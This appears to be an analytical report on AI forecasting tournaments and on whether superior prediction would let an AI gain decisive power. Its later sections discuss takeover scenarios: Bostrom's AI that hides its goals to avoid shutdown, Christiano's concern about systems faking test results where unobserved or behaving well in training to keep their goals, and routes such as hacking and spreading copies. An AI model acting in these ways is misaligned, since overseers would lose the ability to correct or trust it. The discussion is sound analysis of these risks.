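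The managers' overall ranking was barely better than chance, yet their five favourites captured more money than the best investor's. This is mostly because two projects raised about $482,000 and $429,000, which is 78% of the top five's total (own calculation). Anyone who included both among their favourites therefore captured most of the money available from five picks. Rank correlation gives these two no more weight than projects that raised $10. The last column is the relevant measure for an investor who can back only five projects, and on it the best models had no clear advantage over a crowd of managers.

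On the main measure, combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues expect AI foresight to become widely available, so firms will compete on private data and on how well they act on forecasts. That would resemble Grossman and Stiglitz's market, where information that everyone can buy gives nobody much of an advantage.

Forecasting Kickstarter results is also easier than most business strategy. The outcome is known within weeks, and every forecaster has the same tidy summary. Money pledged by customers is only a rough guide to whether a company will succeed. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Smelser (2026) reports that Csaszar does not claim the "chess moment" for strategy has arrived.

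### How much room is left

AI systems will soon stop improving at forecasting if the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that much of the remaining error in geopolitical forecasting is irreducible, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams.

Daniel Reeves, another computer scientist, supports a similar view with a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others. They compared how well prediction markets and simple statistical models predicted American football results and film revenues. The markets' typical error (root-mean-square error) was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. The football model used only home advantage and the two teams' win-loss records.

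In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander replied that sports are designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people would not watch a game with a certain winner. When so much of the result is chance, even an excellent forecaster can reduce the total error only slightly. The market improved on the simple model by half as much as knowing how good both teams were improved on knowing only which team was at home. For films, the simple model already included how many screens would show each one and how many people had searched for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

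Goel and Reeves's team had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the football comparison for games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of all games. The leading market's error was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the win–loss model and 15.1 for the model that used only home advantage. The market's error was still only about 4% smaller than the win–loss model's (own calculation).

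Alexander is not convinced, because forecasts of world events already beat guesswork by more than the sports results would suggest. In the football study, the prediction market's Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%, while on Metaculus the Pros beat that baseline by 0.13. This is good evidence that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but it doesn't show how much further forecasts can improve, since many of the Metaculus questions may be easy, such as whether a country will bomb a friendly one next month. Alexander puts the chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

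#### Three anchors

Alexander estimates the limit using a scale on which GPT-4 and the average person score about 0, the Pros 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then asks what would happen if the best possible AI improved on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

Alexander's first anchor is the 2010 study. If the AI's gain matched the markets' gain over simple models, it would score 56. The second is Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters, which would take the AI to 65. The third comes from chess, where the strongest programs can now give top players a head start of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns and treats it as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Applying the same multiple to the gap between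 Samotsvety and the Pros gives a score of about 85.

He converts the scores into probabilities, which are easier to picture. For events that a prediction market gives a 50% chance and that do happen, the best possible AI would give an average chance of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the anchor.

These figures are very rough, as Alexander says. He estimated some of the reference scores roughly, relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic, and says the true answer could be totally different if AI is much better or worse than past technologies. The anchors are also slightly inconsistent. A 15-point lead for Samotsvety produces the second anchor's 65, but would put the third at 95, not 85 (own calculation). A score of 85 is also further from perfect than it sounds, since a perfect forecaster would give these events 100%, not 62%.

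### What the gains would be worth

An average probability of 54% sounds hardly better than a coin toss, but it understates how often the forecaster is right. Suppose the AI is calibrated and always moves from the market's 50% to either q or 1 − q. With probability q it leans the right way and gives q to what happens. Otherwise it gives 1 − q. Its average probability on the truth is therefore

q² + (1 − q)²

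For this to equal 54%, q must be about 64%. The table applies the same formula to all three anchors. It then gives the value to the farmer who chooses between millet, rice and a mixture, and the growth rate of a gambler who follows Kelly's rule at even money. All figures after the first column are this report's own calculations.

| Average probability on what happens | Share of calls right | Brier score | Value to the farmer (maximum 0.75) | Growth per bet |
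|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64% | 0.23 | 0 | 4% |
| 56% | 67% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 62% | 74% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13% |

The farmer gets almost nothing from the first two, because forecasts that weak rarely justify giving up the mixture. Even the most optimistic anchor gives the farmer less than a sixth of the value of perfect information. The gambler does very well in every row, doubling their money about every 17 bets at 4% a bet and about every five or six at 13%.

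The gambler's column assumes that the market price stays at 50% however much the AI and its rivals bet. It also covers only questions priced at 50%, and there is less to gain when the price is near 0% or 100%.

Different kinds of forecaster can also have the same average. An AI with a 64% chance of being right on every question would give an average probability of 54% to what happens. So would an AI that gave the right answer with certainty on 8% of questions and a probability of 50% on the rest. But the second AI would be worth 0.06 to the farmer instead of nothing, and the gambler's money would grow by about 6% a bet. At an average of 62%, this kind of AI would be certain on 24% of questions and worth 0.18 to the farmer (own calculations). Tournament averages don't distinguish between the two kinds, so a decision-maker would need the full record of individual forecasts.

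Greater accuracy may also mean earlier warning. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Those eight extra months could be worth far more than a few points on a leaderboard. For the owner of the riverside warehouse, an early forecast that was right 80% of the time was worth more than a perfect one that came too late to move most of the stock.

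### What tournaments leave out

Tournament organisers decide which events matter, define them precisely and set a date for the answer, which is a large part of the work in most real decisions. Alexander gives the example of a pandemic that nobody had thought to ask about, where the valuable step would have been to notice the risk. He thinks that skill at finding questions and skill at answering them are more valuable together than separately. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions. The tournaments described here don't test that claim.

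Most tournament questions also ask what will happen, while a decision-maker needs to know what would happen after each possible action. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. (A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs.)

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a forecaster says that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. The opposition may be more likely to win because the economy is already failing, in which case keeping it out of office would not prevent the recession. Researchers can seldom check a causal forecast, because they see the result of only one of the possible actions. The institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which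 researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Freeciv is far simpler than a real economy, but the institute could at least use it to measure how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones.

Forecasting is harder when rivals can react. A competitor may cut its prices once it sees a firm's plans, whereas the projects in the Kickstarter study had no reason to react to being ranked. Csaszar and colleagues note that their study did not test such reactions, or outcomes that depend on how well the forecaster's own firm carries out its decision.

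Tournaments also provide little evidence about forecasting accuracy for distant or unprecedented events. Forecasters in the cup predict only about four months ahead. A Mantic forecaster told the Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts attribute these mistakes to a long run of correlated bad luck, while others suspect that reasoning from base rates works badly when a field is changing this fast.

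Finally, nobody in a tournament has to act on the forecasts. "Telling the Future" suggests that the real difficulty may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts. One question in the September cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to a ship, the *Hondius*, would affect at least five people who had not been passengers. A bot could earn full points for the right answer even if nobody used its forecast to prevent infections.

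## Arguments about whether better prediction would bring decisive power

Unlike a tournament bot, the AI system in arguments about takeover chooses its own questions, acts on its predictions and keeps what it gains. It would need accurate forecasts, but also several things that tournaments don't measure.

### Bostrom's strategist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he calls the power at stake a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position strong enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. It adds that the advantage depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that could have let an agent dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

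Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI system reach that position: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing is the closest to forecasting. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes it as the skill for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.

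In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, then works out a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals. It may hide those goals so that its programmers don't shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it carries out the plan openly. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's notes on the chapter, Bostrom's conclusion holds "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that humans have arranged in advance.

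*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Forecasting supplies only some of the cognitive means. If a system had to rely on better forecasts alone, the argument would need six premises:

- The edge is large. The system forecasts far better than its rivals on the questions that decide who holds power.
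- Its actions respond to its forecasts.
- Its actions can change outcomes, or at least what those outcomes cost.
- Its capacity can grow, so that success in small contests pays for entry into larger ones.
- Its rivals lack equally good forecasts and can't infer them from what the system does.
- Its gains compound faster than its opponents adapt.

Financial markets suit this argument better than most settings, and even there the Medallion fund stopped growing at about $10 billion.

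Compounding also takes time. Suppose a system starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth and needs half of it to outweigh everyone else. If its wealth grows by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%, it needs about 30 years. At Medallion's 66% a year before fees, it needs about 14. A tenfold gain in military effectiveness would let it match opponents about three times its size, by the square law of combat, but would only cut the 30 years to about 25. If rivals copy the method after six months, the system's share rises from 0.1% to only about 0.13%, even at the 66% rate (own calculations).

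These figures assume that growth is steady and that wealth converts directly into power. They would not apply to a system that found a much faster route to power, but that system would need more than good price forecasts.

### How far ahead a better forecaster can see

In their late 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will surpass people in many fields. They doubt that long-term strategy will be one of them, because they expect diminishing returns to information-processing skill as the planning horizon grows.

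Barak and Edelman's main example is weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days. Further ahead, this lead shrinks until the complex models do no better than a simple rule, such as predicting the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman think macroeconomic forecasting is similar. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which people can answer with rules of thumb, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can forecast well.

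A standard formula for chaotic systems makes the point more precise. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present contains a small error ε, and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is εe^(λt). If the forecast is useless once its error reaches a tolerated level Δ, it remains useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Halving the initial error extends T by ln 2/λ, the time an error takes to double. Cutting the initial error a thousandfold extends T by about ten doubling times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table gives two cases (own calculations).

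| Cut in initial error | Extra bits of precision | Extra horizon if errors double every two days | Extra horizon if errors double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 7 days | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 20 days | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 40 days | 20 years |

Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the unit. Each extra bit of precision extends the forecast by the same amount, while each fixed reduction in error extends it by more than the last, because it is a larger share of the remaining error. Returns to observations diminish steeply. If a forecaster reduces errors by averaging independent measurements, halving the error takes four times as many measurements, and a thousandfold reduction takes a million times as many.

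The formula assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works, so real forecasts fail sooner than it predicts. It also applies only while errors are small. Barak and Edelman say they use "chaotic" loosely and don't claim that companies or countries meet the formal definition. It is unclear what λ would be for politics, or whether a single rate could describe it.

A few extra doubling times can still be a large advantage over a rival. Suppose people start with an error one-eighth of the tolerated level, so their forecasts stay useful for three doubling times. A system with a thousandth of their initial error can forecast for about thirteen. Its advantage is limited to plans that depend on conditions between three and thirteen doubling times ahead, where only the system has a useful forecast (own calculation). An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its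 enemy might use that lead to choose when to invade.

#### Slow and fast variables

In a discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on LessWrong, a forum for debating AI risk, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to the use of chaos theory. Many chaotic systems eventually settle into a stable pattern that doesn't depend on where they started, but she points out that wealth and technology have grown for a long time without doing so. She argues that both can still grow much further, which leaves room for an AI system to plan better than people.

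Barak replies that a fairly simple baseline best approximates the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise over the long run. This is a good answer to the question of who can forecast growth, since anyone can extend a trend line, but a weaker answer to the question of who can steer it. A system might gain lasting power by acquiring a growing resource early, even if it could not predict elections.

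### Planning without a long forecast

An agent that can keep observing and revising its plan may not need to predict far ahead. Someone driving across a continent needs a rough route and a good view of the next hundred metres. In the formula, a fresh observation brings the error back to ε, so an agent that observes again before time T has passed always has a usable forecast. If errors double every two days, an agent that checks its position every day can follow a plan that lasts for years.

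Barak and Edelman would accept much of this. They are arguing against strategies like a chess program's sacrifice of its queen for an advantage many moves later, which can be justified only with an enormous tree of moves and replies. They see little evidence that such strategies work in business or politics, where too much is unpredictable. Replanning makes these strategies less necessary, though it can't rescue an agent from an irreversible mistake, such as an admiral's loss of a fleet.

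Acting faster can also substitute for predicting better. Suppose forecast errors double every day, and a committee takes five days to act on an observation while an AI system takes an hour. By the time each acts, the committee's error has grown 32-fold and the system's by 3%. To match the system's accuracy, the committee would have to start with about 31 times less error (own calculation). But the committee can hand urgent decisions to fast, narrow tools, as operators of nuclear reactors already do.

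Another reply on LessWrong is that uncertainty gives an agent a reason to gather resources that are useful whatever happens. Gathering them takes only ordinary foresight, and it may look harmless because people and companies do the same. Barak answers that a system with ordinary foresight would be one more power-seeker in a world that already has many.

#### More plans to choose from

Better forecasters may also find better questions and policies, a benefit that a fixed list of questions leaves out. Suppose the possible plans vary in value with a standard deviation of σ, and a forecaster's estimates have a correlation γ with their true values. If the forecaster picks the most promising of n plans, the average gain over a random choice is

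γσ × (expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution)

The expected highest draw is 1.54 for ten plans, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. An excellent forecaster with a correlation of 0.9 who considers ten plans therefore gains 1.39σ, slightly less than the 1.46σ gained by a mediocre one with a correlation of 0.3 who considers a million (own calculations).

Searching more plans also has diminishing returns, since going from a thousand plans to a million raises the gain by only half. The formula also assumes that the plans differ and that the estimates are equally accurate for unusual and ordinary plans. A forecaster that has learned from past events may be least reliable about the unusual plans that score highest. Still, a system could gain a good deal by considering options that nobody else has time to examine, even if it doesn't forecast any one of them especially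 well.

#### One exploitable domain

A reader's comment on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI system needs only one domain where elaborate strategy gives it a significant advantage, and that the essay's arguments are too heuristic to rule out every such domain. The comment is right that ruling out every domain is harder than finding one. But an advantage in one domain is decisive only if the domain is large or if success there leads to success in others. The trader who turned $35 into $1.94 million found an exploitable domain and then ran out of easy profits. The ability to break into any computer could be decisive, because so much else depends on computers.

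### Engineers, chief executives and Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman predict that an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would. Others can test an engineer's design before anyone builds it, but the results of a chief executive's strategy may take years to appear, and even then people may disagree about whether it worked.

Training may also favour engineers. If each step of a task has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.5% of fifty-step attempts do (own calculation). A system that learns only from final success would therefore get little feedback on long tasks. This is an obstacle to one way of training AI systems, but it doesn't limit what they can learn in other ways. Language models, for example, picked up a good deal about how events unfold over years by learning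 to predict the next word.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to men who later entered various professions. The table lists some of these professions, with test scores in standard deviations above the average and annual earnings in Swedish kronor.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
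| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |

If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders should score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much.

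That standard is too demanding. Suppose the top jobs go to the one man in a thousand with the highest total on many traits, and cognitive ability has a correlation r with that total. These men would average 3.37r standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. For that average to reach 3, r would have to be 0.89, so little else could matter. The actual average for large companies is 0.85, which implies an r of about 0.25, as if cognitive ability were one of sixteen equally important, independent traits (own calculations).

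A correlation of 0.25 supports a weaker version of their claim, that cognitive ability is a modest part of what gets someone to the top. It doesn't show how well people perform in those positions. Voters may choose a mayor because they trust her, and able people may prefer medicine to politics. The scores would then reflect who wanted the job and who was chosen for it, however useful intelligence is in office.

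Selection also distorts comparisons among leaders. Someone with little charm who still became a chief executive probably had more of something else, such as intelligence. Intelligence and charm will therefore tend to be negatively correlated among chief executives, even if they are unrelated in the population. A researcher who compared only chief executives could find that the most intelligent did no better than the rest, because they were weaker in other ways.

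The table contains some evidence for the opposite view. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and pay nearly triples. Large companies may choose abler people because ability is worth more to them, although abler people may also build larger companies.

Barak and Edelman's division of jobs by time horizon is doubtful too. Another reader points out that mathematicians may pursue a research programme for decades, while many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If so, the high scores of scientists and engineers are not evidence that cognitive ability matters only for short-term work.

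The human range of intelligence is also narrow. A reply on LessWrong notes that intelligence far beyond that range might still bring large gains, even if other traits decide who succeeds among very clever people. The Swedish scores give no evidence either way about a system outside the range. They also come from a general test, which is only a rough guide to forecasting accuracy.

### Rivals with AI of their own

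A chess master has to play without a chess program, but people in business and politics can use whatever AI they have. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and people who use AI for short-term tasks. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI, and they expect the second to have no overwhelming advantage.

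Their argument depends on a human leader still being useful when AI does most of the work. One critic on LessWrong gives the example of Jeff Bezos running Amazon. He might read 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI chief executive could take in records of every customer's behaviour, perhaps tens of millions of times as much information. If the extra information improves the company's strategy, the AI chief executive has an advantage. If short-term AI systems can instead process it all and present Bezos with an obvious choice, they are effectively setting the strategy, and he is no longer needed.

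This is a serious difficulty, but the extra information might greatly improve thousands of small decisions, such as those about prices and deliveries, while hardly affecting the few large ones. Barak and Edelman's horizon argument gives reason to expect this. Amazon would then need AI for the small decisions, and who made the large ones would matter little for profits. Bezos might still matter for trust, since partners and regulators may prefer to deal with a person whose interests they think they understand.

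The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also doubts that an AI system would outwit humanity with an incomprehensible plan, but he thinks people may not be able to rely on their AI assistants. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it faking its test results, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to fake results only where nobody will notice. A system with some arbitrary long-term goal may also behave well in training so that its developers don't change the goal.

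If many systems turned out this way, the AI systems defending people might side with the attackers. The attackers would then not need better forecasts than their opponents, because they would have taken most of their opponents' capacity. Barak and Edelman's argument about rivals therefore depends on people's AI systems remaining loyal, and no result about forecasting can show whether they will.

#### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

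Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Barak and Edelman in doubting that AI will surpass assisted people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. They think this is especially likely to hold for teams with simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly survived so far, because the leading bots have matched but not beaten Metaculus's Pros. They would expect a tie if both sides had nearly reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but a tie could also last a season or two if the bots were about to pull ahead. The next few contests should therefore be more informative than those of 2025, when everyone agreed that the bots were behind.

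The word "meaningfully" may make the prediction hard to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A gambler with a lead of 0.05 bits per question who could keep betting at the Pros' odds would double their money about every 20 questions (own calculation), though the same lead might look trivial on a leaderboard.

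They also argue more generally that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for AI's impact, and that people have gained power mainly through technology. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. If AI is one more tool, it adds to the power of the people who use it, and it may not be more intelligent than they are in any useful sense.

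Barak and Edelman make a similar point about the scale of the economy, which has grown 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution while human brains stayed the same. This history shows that better tools can add enormously to power when intelligence stays fixed, but not how much greater intelligence would add with the same tools, which nobody has tested.

### Data, judgement and opponents who adapt

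Military planners may soon have more predictions than they can use. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. They argue that data and judgement become more valuable as predictions become easier to make, because they are used together with prediction.

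Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to be most useful where data are plentiful and the aims are clear, as in logistics and administration. If the aims are clear but data are poor, an automated weapon may fire on civilians or its own side. Intelligence work has plenty of data but needs people to decide what matters. They expect people to keep their advantage in strategy and command, which tend to lack both good data and clear aims.

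In war, the opponent can also affect the quality of the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to feed false data to an AI system, to attack the alliances and public support behind it, or to change the problem it has learned to solve. They think war could become longer and less decisive as a result. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) repeat the argument that war may lack the data and judgement that AI prediction depends on. The trade publication OODA Loop quotes their view that AI's overall effect on decision-making is "indeterminate".

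Sometimes a rival can thwart a forecaster by acting at random. A footballer who tosses a coin before each penalty leaves the goalkeeper with an even chance of guessing the right side, however well the goalkeeper knows the footballer's habits. But a player who is much better at shooting left gives up some goals by shooting right. Forecasting is therefore most useful against opponents who have only one good option or who don't know that anyone can predict them. Secrecy keeps opponents from finding out, but it also limits how often the forecaster can act, as the Allies found when they held back from attacking U-boats to protect their secret.

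Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument fits armies better than it fits an AI takeover. An army has to agree on its aims with politicians, allies and its own officers, and faster predictions don't make that easier. An AI system with its own goals would already have its aims settled. The economics of complements implies that judgement becomes more valuable when prediction gets easier, but it doesn't guarantee that people will supply that judgement. However, any forecaster needs good data, including an AI system that nobody controls.

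### Power that doesn't come from forecasting

A system could gain decisive power without forecasting distant events any better than people do. People often cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of small forces overcoming much larger ones. The Spaniards had no better idea than their opponents of what the next decade would bring, but they had steel, horses and local allies, and the diseases they brought killed much of the population.

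One LessWrong reply to Barak and Edelman makes the same point about AI. If a superintelligent system had no advantage in long-term planning, it would make simple short-term plans that used its other skills. It might break into computer networks, spread copies of itself, design new technology and persuade people to build it. Each step would be an engineer's task in Barak and Edelman's sense, the kind of work where they expect AI's advantage to be greatest.

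They would answer that people could use short-term AI to secure their computers and watch for such attacks. The dispute is then about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same skills, and evidence about elections or the weather hardly bears on it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The break-ins took skill at intrusion rather than long-range forecasting.

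Persuasion is a separate route to power. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with it, and compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone. A critic replies that people are better at this than other dogs are, since they can distract the dog or offer it something it prefers. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict more specifically that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think tests in which AI persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity reveal little about this, because people often give to charity anyway. A persuader needs to predict how one person will respond in the next few minutes, a much shorter forecast than most strategies require.

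The line between forecasting and technology depends on how broadly one defines prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay define it as filling in missing information, which includes recognising images, translating text and playing Go. A chemist who predicts which catalyst will work is also forecasting in this sense. Evidence that people are near the limit of geopolitical forecasting therefore doesn't show that they are near the limit of predicting which machines, medicines or weapons will work.
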